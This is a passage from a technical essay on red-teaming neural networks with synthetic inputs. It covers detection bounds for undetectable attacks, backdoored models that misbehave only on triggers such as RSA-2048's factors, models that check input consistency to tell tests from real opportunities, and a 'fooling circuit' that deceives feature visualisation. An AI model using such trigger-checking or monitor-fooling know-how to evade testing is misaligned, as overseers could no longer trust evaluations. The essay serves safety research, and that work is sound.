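where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is a perfect illusory attack if it changes some observations and the divergence is still zero.

The definition works because the divergence limits every possible detector. Let α be a detector's false-alarm rate and β its rate of missed attacks. Then

α ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL(ρ ‖ ρ′)

The left side is zero only when α = 1 − β, meaning the detector raises an alarm equally often with and without an attack. No detector can therefore beat guessing at zero divergence. At a divergence of 0.1, a detector with 3% false alarms can catch at most about 17% of attacks. Divergence adds up over independent episodes, so after 20 episodes it reaches 2 and the limit rises to about 89%. A small mismatch that is hard to detect in one short test may be easy to detect for an agent that remembers many tests.

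Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate a perfect attack with a one-step task. The task starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which makes the attack detectable. The undetectable attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent then observes state 1 with probability ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The observation is wrong in two-thirds of episodes, and the expected reward falls to 1/6.

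A perfect attack requires the attacker to control every observation, know the true state and the agent's full history, and be able to sample how the environment and the agent behave. For four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers built perfect attacks by choosing false starting states with the right frequency, then generating every later observation from the task's own physics and the agent's actions. In effect, the agent acts in a second, internally consistent world. A red team that wanted the same guarantee would need a statistically exact simulator that responded correctly to whatever the model did.

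In those tasks, an automatic detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught nearly all conventional attacks but very few ε-illusory ones, partly because the researchers set ε for each task according to the detector's sensitivity. Ten people who watched videos of the two simplest tasks also recognised the conventional attacks, but they judged ε-illusory and untouched videos to be normal about equally often. This viewer study is too small to rule out a modest difference.

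Illusory attacks match the observations themselves. A red team only has to match whatever the model extracts from the observations, which is a weaker requirement by the data processing inequality.

### Whether a matched input is still a valid test

A synthetic input could match natural statistics but no longer test what the red team wanted. Suppose one unit responds to wheels that point upwards. Its activation over ordinary street photographs has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, and a real overturned ambulance would raise it to 4, which is 13 standard deviations above the mean. In a rendering of the same scene, the smooth surfaces also put a texture feature 2 standard deviations off. If the loss is half the sum of the squared scaled deviations, as in the three-number example, the wheels contribute about 85 and the texture contributes 2. The optimiser will therefore mainly remove the upturned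 wheels, which are the point of the test, and do little to correct the texture artefact.

The tester can leave the wheel unit out of the loss or use photographs of overturned vehicles as the reference set. Leaving units out requires knowing which features represent the situation, and a tester who knew that would already understand the network quite well. Changing the reference set requires photographs that may not exist. This problem is worst for the situations that matter most, such as a war or a future event that nobody can describe in detail. Photographs of similar events help only if the model treats the new event as a mixture of familiar ones, which is part of what the tester needs to find out.

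Optimisation can also find an image that matches the statistics of natural images but resembles them in no other way. Matching the mean and standard deviation of every channel in a 512-channel layer imposes only 1,024 conditions on the 150,528 values of an AlexNet-sized image. Around a typical solution, the pixels can still change slightly in roughly 149,500 independent directions without disturbing the match, and the loss is no lower for natural images than for other images that match equally well.

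A red team has a good reply to this last objection, based on Christiano's standard that an input only has to look real to the model. If a strange pattern puts the network into the same internal state as a real overturned ambulance would, the network will respond the same way to both. Researchers can deliberately build metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. By the first result above, the red team's reply is correct whenever the match covers everything the later computation uses.

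But the reply depends on that condition, and matching a few thousand summary numbers doesn't meet it. Reference statistics from ordinary streets can establish only that a state is typical of natural photographs, not that a real overturned ambulance would cause it. Someone also has to judge the model's answer. If every human observer sees the optimised picture as a meaningless texture, it isn't clear that "ambulance" is the right label or that any other label is wrong. Judging whether an action is harmful is harder still, because that depends on what is supposed to be happening.

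If a model fails a test on an imperfect input, developers can investigate whether any real situation would cause the same failure. A pass on an imperfect input is much weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well because of the imperfection.

### Triggers that no tester can build

Christiano illustrates the limiting case with a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The model can check a candidate pair with a single multiplication, but nobody knows how to find the pair in a reasonable time, and as of December 2026 nobody had published the factors. A red team could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that makes it misbehave.

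Feature matching can't help when a model is dangerous only if its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. If gradient descent on the input led to those primes, it would be a method for factoring the number. Matching the reference statistics would also steer the search away from the factors. Suppose one unit is 1 when the input contains the correct factors and 0 otherwise. It has been 0 on every recorded input, so its reference mean and variance are both 0. Matching these statistics would keep the unit at 0, so the test would exclude the one state in which the model is dangerous.

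Hubinger points out that the same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. For instance, a model might behave well until the year is 2030. A tester can type that date, but inventing consistent news and documents to go with it is much harder. Another of Hubinger's examples is an input that contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When Hubinger wrote in 2019, nobody knew whether such an input existed, so an adversary who had to prove that the trigger was possible could not have done so.

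Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a check by accident, because no training example rewards it. But a model capable of planning could choose the condition itself. ARC gives the example of a system that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects somebody to solve one day.

### Testing internal states and descriptions

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to deal with inputs that nobody can build. Instead of an actual input, the adversary produces a pseudo-input, a description of a class of inputs such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs of that kind.

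Pseudo-inputs need much the same limits as direct control of a model's internals. It must be easy for the adversary to find any failure that exists, but also easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. This rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because every model fails on those by definition and we learn nothing about a particular model from its failure.

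Hubinger replaces this hard restriction with probabilities. Write α for the pseudo-input that the adversary chooses and C for the event that model M behaves unacceptably. The penalty in training is

L = P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy)

where "x ~ deploy" means that x is an input the model will meet in use. The first factor is the chance that the described situation occurs. The second is the chance that the model then misbehaves. If the overseer gives the factors of RSA-2048 a 2% chance of ever appearing in an input, and the model is certain to misbehave when they do, the penalty is 0.02. An absurd description gets a tiny first factor and drops out on its own.

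The product is the probability that the situation occurs and the model fails in it, so it cannot exceed the total probability of failure. The two are equal when the description covers every failure. If a model has ten separate triggers, each contributing 0.001 to the probability of failure, a description of one of them gives a penalty of 0.001, while the true risk is about 0.01.

With this formula, most of the difficulty is in estimating the two probabilities. In Hubinger's scheme, an overseer estimates them. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as people working with many copies of it. An overseer made from a misaligned model may be misaligned too, so Hubinger suggests building it from an earlier version that the developers already trust, and checking often enough that the new version can't become able to deceive the old one between checks. The overseer must also know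 more about the model's workings than the model itself does. It can be uncertain by default and penalise anything opaque, which helps with bad models. Good models are harder to handle because, to be usable, they must be transparent enough for the overseer to become confident that they are safe.

Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without suitable transparency methods. By contrast, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes designing relaxed adversarial training schemes while assuming that no interpretability tools exist. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a scheme that works without such tools should also work with them. However, it makes the overseer's estimates harder to obtain.

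Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, describes a more direct version in Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. A model that plans to misbehave needs to distinguish a real opportunity from a test. It might look for inconsistencies in its inputs, which Shulman compares to failed checksums, which computers use to detect corrupted data. If testers can find how the model represents the result of these checks, they can make it "hallucinate", as he puts it, that the checks have passed, and then see whether the forbidden behaviour follows.

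With the RSA-2048 model, the testers would set the relevant unit to 1, without needing the primes. Shulman adds that the model could suggest which internal changes might work, and that training could reward it for suggestions that expose bad behaviour. He thinks it relatively unlikely that a model could keep holding back while training directly rewarded it for revealing more, but he considers the possibility worth testing.

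This works best if the check has a simple internal form. A model could spread the check over many units in an obscure way, and then no small change would represent "the checks have passed". A harmless model could also appear harmful, because it may contain machinery for predicting how a hostile opponent would act, and a large enough intervention could connect that machinery to the model's own behaviour.

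ARC found a more basic problem while trying to estimate failure rates without finding inputs that cause failures. One of its methods describes each layer's activations by their means and covariances and calculates how these change from layer to layer. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input and passes on both the input and the answer, and the next layer recomputes the property and compares the two answers. The answers always agree on real inputs. But the means and covariances don't capture how the first answer was computed, so the method treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

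The same comparison could expose a tester who sets activations directly. If the tester changes the stored answer but not the input, the next layer will detect a mismatch that no real input could cause. Allowing only states that some input would produce prevents this mismatch but brings back the original problem, because any distribution over such states corresponds to a distribution over inputs. Constructing a state that really contains the factors of RSA-2048, for example, requires knowing the factors. ARC hopes to base its estimates on general properties of the activations that need not belong to any one consistent distribution. When ARC described this approach, it had not yet beaten importance-sampling methods, which draw rare inputs more often and correct for this afterwards.

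### What latent adversarial training has shown

Researchers have tried a simpler relative of these proposals on real networks. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a late part g, and let the adversary change the activations in between:

min over weights of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of Loss( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

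For each training example xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ, the adversary looks for the small change δᵢ that does the most harm. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer despite the change. By design, many of the changed states correspond to no real input, which lets the adversary reach failures it couldn't trigger through inputs alone.

The researchers used a crude rule for which states count as natural. They kept every unit's activation between the same two limits, the lowest and highest values found across all units on the current batch of unaltered examples. They also tried scaling the size limit to each unit's normal spread, as a feature-matching loss would, and found no clear difference.

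The researchers tested the method by planting backdoors, hidden rules that make a network misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. They then trained the network further on data without the triggers. In an image classifier, changing activations gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness than changing pixels. By the researchers' summary measure, the improvement was 68% greater when the trigger was a small patch, but only 1.5% greater when it was a natural feature of the image, which is closer to the rare situations that concern a red team. With a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

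Results with the language model Llama 2 were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in two experiments with different training text. Training with changed activations in an internal layer removed the backdoors better in one experiment, and training with changed word embeddings (the numbers that represent the input words) worked better in the other. Under some settings, both kinds of training made a backdoor stronger. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the changes.

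Later results are stronger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports removing a simple backdoor from the language model Gemma 2 9B with a single weight update and without knowing the trigger. Against a backdoor that produced insecure code, an adversarial version of the method reduced insecure code to the normal rate after about 2,000 examples, while other methods had almost no effect. It also stopped roughly half of the attacks by an adversary who fully controlled the word embeddings and could use values that match no actual words.

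These experiments all measure whether training removes a behaviour. They don't establish which of the altered states a real input could produce, and a red team would need to know that before concluding that a failure in such a state could happen in real use. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, so each network had learned its trigger from examples. A model that chose its own trigger, and had never acted on it, would be a harder case.

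## Experiments that generate images from feature statistics

Only experiments can show how closely gradient descent matches natural feature statistics in a real network, and what the resulting images look like. Researchers have generated many such images, but not to find rare failures, so their results are only indirectly relevant to red teams.

### Textures

Textures such as gravel or tree bark make a good first case because they have no overall layout to reproduce. Gatys and colleagues ran a photograph of a texture through VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers that had been trained to recognise objects. They recorded Gram matrices at several depths in the network to summarise which channels were active together. Then they adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until its Gram matrices matched those of the photograph.

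Matching only the first layer produced little more than noise with the right mix of coarse and fine detail. Each deeper layer added larger-scale structure because its units respond to larger patches of the image. When the researchers matched every layer up to the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, they found the synthetic versions of natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. Matching deeper layers brought no improvement. Even a far smaller set of statistics, the average activations of 1,024 channels from five layers, was enough to produce textures the researchers considered interesting.

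The method failed on ordinary photographs. It kept small pieces of the scene intact but scattered them, so a photograph of an ambulance would come out as wheels, windows and snow in no particular arrangement. Very regular man-made patterns, such as brick walls, also came out wrong.

The choice of network mattered too. With one very similar to AlexNet, the textures never fully matched the source's statistical structure, even with all the constraints, and a grid pattern covered the result. The researchers blamed the network's larger filters and the larger steps between filter positions. Such a grid would be a problem for a red team because it distinguishes every optimised picture from a photograph.

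One source photograph had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the generated textures had a box in roughly the same place, although a Gram matrix does not record positions. The cause was a set of channels in VGG-19 that activate only along the edges of an image, possibly because the network pads its images with zeros. Matched statistics can therefore carry information that their formula appears to leave out.

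### The same textures from an untrained network

Gatys and colleagues also tried VGG-19's architecture with random weights. It produced no usable textures, and they concluded that learned features were crucial.

A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) used an untrained network with a single layer. Their best version had 1,024 channels, with random filters in eight sizes from 3 to 55 pixels across. They judged by eye that its textures often rivalled those from VGG-19 and sometimes surpassed them, especially for brick walls and grids. Filters derived from real image patches did no better than random ones.

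They suspect that the earlier attempt failed because the optimiser stopped too soon. An optimiser such as L-BFGS stops when further progress looks negligible, so they multiplied the loss by ten million to keep it going. They also used a much simpler network, so this explanation is plausible but not established. When some statistics can't be matched, the stopping rule is worth checking before concluding that the match is impossible.

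The textures looked right, even though the untrained network had learned nothing about gravel, because the method combined many local filters, multiplied their outputs in pairs and averaged over positions. This works whether or not the filters detect meaningful features. A convincing picture therefore mainly shows that the optimiser matched the target statistics, and is weak evidence that the tester has captured what a trained network has learned or uses.

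Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also scored their random-filter textures with VGG-19's Gram loss. For grid-like textures, the random-filter versions had a lower loss than textures optimised directly against VGG-19. So an image that matches one rich set of features can also match those of a network that wasn't used to make it.

This is partly because optimisation through a deep network gets stuck more easily. The random-filter textures were also less varied and closer to the original photograph. In a few trials with deeper random networks, the optimiser rebuilt the reference image exactly. An exact copy matches every statistic of every network but is useless as a new test.

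### DeepInversion

DeepInversion, a method by Yin and colleagues, matches feature statistics stored from a whole training set, whereas texture synthesis matches those of a single reference image. DeepInversion's loss combines the classification error for a chosen label, such as "dog", with the pixel penalties and the mismatch in feature statistics.

To test whether the generated images had any usable content, the researchers used knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of an existing network (the teacher). They trained the student only on generated images and then tested it on real photographs. If the generated images contained nothing like real objects, the student should do badly on this test.

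One experiment added the terms of the loss one at a time, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Parts of the loss | VGG-11 teaching VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaching ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| Plus pixel penalties | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| Plus feature statistics | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
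| Plus disagreement with the student | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| The teacher itself | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The feature statistics made by far the largest difference, 44 to 61 percentage points. The last addition favours images that the teacher can label but the student can't yet, which increases variety.

The teacher gave the intended label to sample images from each of these versions, including the ones that looked like noise. A tester therefore learns very little when a network correctly names the object in an optimised picture.

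DeepInversion also works on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Using a ResNet-50 classifier, it produced images of recognisable objects in sensible surroundings, such as a balloon among clouds or a catamaran on water. Four other networks gave the intended label to 80–94% of these images, compared with 7–28% of images made without the feature statistics. Matching the statistics evidently pushed the images towards content that other networks also recognise, rather than patterns that only ResNet-50 responds to.

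Yin and colleagues also report the Inception score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the set as a whole covers many labels. DeepInversion scored 60.6, compared with 6.2 without the feature statistics. BigGAN, an image generator trained on real photographs, scored between 178 and 203. The Inception score favours DeepInversion because the method optimises its images to get a confident label.

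High student accuracy is harder to reach on ImageNet. The table gives results for two tasks. In one, a ResNet-50 learned from scratch to copy a teacher with 77.26% accuracy. In the other, the researchers deleted half the filters of a trained ResNet-50, which cut its accuracy to 1.9%, then retrained the remaining network to copy the original.

| Source of images | New student after 90 passes | Network with half its filters deleted |
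|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 69.8% |
| MS COCO photographs | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| BigGAN images | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepInversion images | 68.0% | 55.9% |

The sets held between 100,000 and 215,000 images, so small differences in results may reflect set size. Although MS COCO is a separate collection of photographs, both networks learned more from it than from images optimised for thousands of steps to match ImageNet's statistics.

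With longer training and pairs of images blended together, the DeepInversion student reached 73.8%, 3.5 points below its teacher. This is the paper's headline result, but the students trained on real photographs did not get the longer training. When training length was equal, the DeepInversion student reached 68.0%, compared with 76.1% for a student trained on real photographs.

The pictures lack detail in their backgrounds, where grass is plain green and sea is plain blue. Yin and colleagues think the classifier may have kept only the information that helps it choose a label. In a test with an overturned ambulance, snow and darkness might be simplified in the same way, although they are part of the situation.

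The generated images may also lack fine distinctions. In another experiment, they replaced the photographs from a network's earlier training while it learned to recognise 200 bird species. Overall accuracy reached 67.6%, close to the 69.1% with real photographs. But when the old and new classes resembled each other, using the images worked no better than an older method that used none.

### Variety, and the gap to real images

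Qin and colleagues found that images optimised against stored statistics can resemble one another too closely. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *NaturalInversion*, measured this using precision, which is roughly how closely generated images resemble real ones, and recall, which is how much of the variety of real images they cover.

DeepInversion generated 50,000 images in the style of CIFAR-10 with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.003. A generator trained on real images scored 0.70 and 0.44. These scores suggest that many of DeepInversion's images were passable individually, but that together they covered almost none of the variety in the real dataset.

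NaturalInversion uses the same loss as DeepInversion, but its gradient descent adjusts the weights of a small generator network that produces the images, rather than adjusting the pixels directly. It starts a new generator for each batch. It also feeds the classifier's activations back into the image and learns how strong each colour channel should be.

These changes raised recall to 0.28 and lowered the Fréchet distance from 197 to 76, compared with 29 for the generator with access to real data. NaturalInversion also matched the feature statistics more closely than DeepInversion did, so DeepInversion's weakness came partly from incomplete optimisation.

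On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained on the synthetic images, with the disagreement term included, reached 94.87% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for the same network trained on real images. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures but 100 classes instead of 10. There the student reached 72.82%, compared with 76.87% for the network trained on real images.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version that kept one generator for all batches, and its scores agreed poorly with one another. On CIFAR-100, its images looked more realistic than DeepInversion's, improving the Fréchet distance from 152 to 87 and precision from 0.41 to 0.75, but the accuracy of students trained on them fell from 42% to 20%. The students probably learned less because the images were so repetitive. Recall was only 0.01 for both methods. Restarting the generator for each batch raised recall to 0.15 and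 student accuracy to 57%.

Student accuracy thus depends heavily on the variety of the images. Variety matters less to a red team that needs one convincing picture of one event, but it still has some value, because a model could learn to recognise a look that all the team's pictures share.

### Matching one photograph

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *IMAGINE*, took their reference statistics from a single guide photograph instead of a training set. They matched each channel's mean and standard deviation at four layers of a ResNet-50, along with the label the network gave the photograph.

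The result contained recognisable objects, often in a new pose or place. When the researchers left out the deepest of the four layers, the objects broke apart and merged with the background. This fits the texture experiments, where deeper layers determined larger structures.

Wang and colleagues found that the images had unrealistic fine detail even with all four layers. They therefore added a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish small patches of the synthetic image from patches of the guide, and optimised the image to make this harder. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs of images, comparing IMAGINE with a guided version of DeepInversion, which used feature statistics but no discriminator. For pictures of objects, they chose IMAGINE's image as more realistic 99% of the time.

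Matching the means and standard deviations left pixel differences that the discriminator detected. The network under test might be able to detect some of them too, which could matter to a red team even though it may not care whether people find the images realistic.

Guided DeepInversion's images scored higher than IMAGINE's on an automatic measure of diversity, although human judges favoured IMAGINE. Visual artefacts in the DeepInversion images raised the score because they counted as differences from the guide, so relying on the score alone would have meant choosing the worse images.

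IMAGINE can also take its statistics from two pictures. In one demonstration, the deepest layer's targets came from a piece of clip art and those of the three earlier layers from a photograph. The output had the outline of the drawing and the surface appearance of the photograph. A tester with a rendered ambulance needs something very similar, with the deepest layer's targets taken from the rendering and the earlier layers' targets from a real winter street. Wang and colleagues showed only a few examples, none of which depicted a rare event.

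Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) used the DeepInversion loss to attack privacy in *See through Gradients*. In some forms of shared training, participants share gradients with each other but keep their photographs private. The attack, GradInversion, starts from noise and searches for images that would have produced the shared gradients.

Matching gradients alone gave noisy pictures in which parts of different photographs ran together. Adding the feature statistics and the two pixel penalties made the pictures much clearer. The distance to the originals fell from 0.92 to 0.66, where 0 means a perfect likeness. The researchers added all three terms at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the feature statistics alone.

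The full method reached a distance of 0.48 when its target was the exact statistics of the eight hidden photographs, but only 0.63 when its target was the network's stored averages. The more specific statistics gave better pictures, which supports using winter street photographs as a reference for a winter street. But the advantage is probably smaller for a tester, because the exact statistics also contain information about the eight photographs.

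Runs that start from different noise put the same object in slightly different places. The researchers corrected for this by doing several runs together and pulling the images towards their average. A tester who wants an ambulance in a certain lane would also have to specify its position separately.

### Fixing the frequency content

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a different method to produce natural-looking images in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Feature visualisation searches for an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, to show what the unit has learned. In modern networks, this search tends to produce fine-grained noise.

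Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in light to fine grain. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Fel and colleagues compared earlier visualisations for a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs and found that the visualisations had far too much strength in the fine waves. They did not see this excess in visualisations for older networks such as VGG.

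One method fixes every Fourier magnitude at its average over natural images and uses gradient descent to optimise only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimisation can still produce a wide range of recognisable content. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimise. Unlike a smoothness penalty, this constraint needs no weight, because the image has natural magnitudes at every step.

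The researchers used activations in a network's intermediate layers to measure how far each visualisation was from real photographs of the same class. For a vision transformer, the distance fell from 1,817 with the older method to 1,097. The standard Fréchet distance improved much less, from 258 to 242. Other networks also recognised the new images more often. For example, VGG-16 labelled 50% of the transformer's images correctly, compared with 30% with the older method.

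The lower internal distance is encouraging because Fel and colleagues constrained only the pixels, but the activations also moved closer to natural ones. To judge whether 1,097 is close enough, though, a tester would also need to know how far real photographs typically lie from one another.

In a study with 174 participants, each person saw visualisations for a unit and then guessed which of two partly covered photographs would activate it more. Participants guessed more accurately with the new visualisations, but did no better with the older ones than with none.

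The more natural images excited the target unit less. When the researchers removed the random cropping and noise that stabilise the optimisation, the unit's response rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the Fréchet distance worsened from 208 to 325. A red team that searches for natural-looking inputs that cause failures should expect a similar trade-off, and some failures may disappear as the naturalness constraint tightens.

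Fel and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If a network has learned to rely on a false cue that lacks a natural mix of frequencies, their constraint would hide it. For a snow scene, a tester could take the magnitudes from photographs of snow, as with the smoothness penalty.

### Vision transformers and recent methods

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and many relied on stored batch statistics. Work on vision transformers, which usually don't store these statistics, has taken several directions since 2025.

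Heo and Choi use only a classification loss and a smoothness penalty. They test the images by using them to quantise a transformer, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation needs some sample images to limit the loss of accuracy. The transformer's ImageNet accuracy was 81.7% before quantisation. With images from ordinary inversion, it was 80.2% at four bits per weight and 80.7% at eight. With images from a method that ran about ten times as fast, it was 80.0% and 80.5%.

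These results are good, but quantisation starts from a network that already works, so it has little to learn from the images. The results also show that images can be useful for quantisation without matching any feature statistics.

Heo and Choi were responding to *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025), which saves time by discarding image patches that seem unimportant. It is not designed to produce high-quality images, and its output does not accurately reproduce the originals.

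Heo and Choi tested whether the choice of patches mattered by discarding 76% of them under four different rules. They kept the patches that received the most attention from the network, those that received the least, a random selection, or the top of the image. On CIFAR-10, student accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.8% under all four rules, compared with 95.4% for the teacher, so the choice of patches made almost no difference. Training an accurate student evidently doesn't require images that resemble photographs.

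Luo and colleagues revived the use of feature statistics to generate images for transformers that learn from medical scans without labels. Their first images were blurred, so they switched to a generator that combines coarse and fine structure. They also added a penalty for images whose features are too similar to one another. Across nine medical tasks, networks trained on the synthetic images retained earlier skills about as well as, or better than, networks with access to stored scans. The method also needed up to 590 times less storage.

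Other researchers use a generator that already produces realistic images. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) combines a classifier with a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many current image generators. Fel and colleagues avoid this approach because nobody can tell which parts of an image come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

This objection matters less to a red team, which wants a realistic picture regardless of where the realism comes from. But the generator may leave its own traces in the picture, as the gap that Yang and colleagues measured across several networks suggests.

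### What the scores do not measure

Inception scores and Fréchet distances are usually computed with a separate classifier, so they measure that classifier's response to the synthetic images rather than the original network's. Student accuracy does depend on the original network, because the student is trained on its outputs. But it measures how much the student can learn from those outputs, and the original network could produce useful outputs for a synthetic image even if it processes that image very differently from a photograph.

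Suppose every optimised picture contained a faint grid, as the textures from the AlexNet-like network did, and one unit in the original network responded to it. The network could still label each picture correctly, students could still learn to tell cats from dogs, and the Fréchet distance might hardly change. But if the network's behaviour depended on that unit, every test with these pictures would be misleading.

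The most direct evidence in these experiments comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images, 10,000 DeepInversion images and 10,000 NaturalInversion images through a ResNet-34. They plotted the activations from early parts of the network in two dimensions, with similar activations close together. DeepInversion's points were bunched together well away from the real ones, even though its loss penalises differences in means and variances throughout the network. NaturalInversion's points were closer to the real ones.

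A two-dimensional plot distorts distances between points that have thousands of coordinates, so it can't show how reliably the network could separate the groups. It also can't show whether DeepInversion's images stood apart because the optimiser had not fully matched the means and variances, or because images can match on both and still differ in other ways. More optimisation would solve only the first problem. To find out which explanation applies, a tester could keep optimising until the remaining mismatch is as small as it is for real photographs, and then train a detector on the activations.

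## Measurements of whether an input looks unnatural to a network

To test whether optimised images still differ from photographs inside a network, researchers can build a detector. It scores each input, usually from the network's activations, and flags the input as unnatural if the score passes a threshold. The threshold also determines the false-positive rate, the share of natural inputs wrongly flagged. A detector that catches 80% of synthetic inputs is useful if it flags 1% of photographs and nearly useless if it flags 75%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many later studies use 5%.

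If a detector can separate synthetic inputs from natural images using one layer's activations, the next layer receives the information that distinguishes them, but the network may not use it. If the detector fails to separate them, the activations may still differ in a way it does not measure.

### Scores and what they miss

A density score measures how crowded the region around an input's activations is. For an input x that the network labels t, kernel density estimation compares the activations F(x) in the last hidden layer with those of all training images s in the set Xₜ that have the same label:

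KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σₛ exp( −‖F(x) − F(s)‖² / σ² )

where σ sets how quickly the contribution of a training image fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. The detector flags inputs with a low total.

A density estimate on the last hidden layer can miss unnatural inputs because that layer mostly represents the label. An image that the network confidently mislabels lands among the training images of the wrong class, where the density is high. Carlini and Wagner tested this with adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 photographs, and 80% of them had a higher density than the original photograph. A rendering with odd textures but an obvious label could presumably have an equally high density.

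The covariance-scaled distance D² can serve as a loss or as a detector that flags inputs far from the natural mean. Unless the detector also has a lower limit, it will pass inputs that are too close to the mean. Normal variation in the other features can also hide a large deviation in one. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent Gaussian features, and a rendering's texture puts one of them 5 standard deviations from its mean. D² rises by about 24, roughly half its usual standard deviation of 45. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector would flag only about 13% of such renderings. A detector that used the largest single deviation would catch nearly all of them, but it would miss a picture with hundreds of features slightly off.

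*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this objection more generally. Feature-distance scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from a different source. The network may not have learned any feature that separates the sources. Even if it has, usually only a few features are informative, and a tester with only natural data can't tell which.

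A trained classifier addresses the second difficulty. The tester collects activations from natural and synthetic inputs and trains a small network or other model to separate them, so the examples determine which features count. However, the classifier may fail on kinds of synthetic input missing from its training examples.

In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) trained several detectors on images altered by one simple method and tested them on images altered by seven others. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on pixel statistics was about 95% accurate on the method it had trained on, but only 51–52% accurate on four of the other methods, where guessing would give 50%. Their own detector, which uses activations, was 85–96% accurate on all seven.

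A rather different check looks at how stable a score is. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the observation that small changes to an input move the score less if the input is natural. If g is an existing score that is high for natural inputs, the method replaces it with the lowest value that any small change δ can produce:

g*(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(x + δ)

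A photograph and an optimised picture might both score 0.9, but a tiny change might lower the photograph's score to 0.88 and the picture's to 0.6.

All of these scores can also flag a real photograph of a rare event. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes inputs that differ from the training data mainly in what they show from inputs that also differ in the kind of image they are. A photograph of an overturned ambulance is unfamiliar only in its content, while a rendering of one is unfamiliar in both ways. The tester wants to remove the rendered look and keep the content, but a single score combines the two. It is fairer to compare the rendering with real photographs of other unusual accidents, which should raise the score for their content alone.

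### Networks that give misleading visualisations

Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It is a good test case because people use these optimised images to draw conclusions about natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether those conclusions are justified. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data.

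They began by building networks that deceive the method on purpose. One of these used Inception-V1, an image classifier, and a "fooling circuit" of six units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers wanted a new unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but gives a doughnut when someone visualises it. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for visualisations, and connected the units in a way that amounts to

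B = max(0, D − kE),  C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),  A = B + C

where k is a large constant. With k = 100, a photograph of a feather might give F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1. Then B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the same as F. During visualisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient descent therefore produces a doughnut.

The circuit depends on E recognising every stage of the optimisation, from the initial noise to the finished picture. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from all stages, and it correctly classified 99.49% of new examples. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could shuffle the visualisations among the units or replace them with any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

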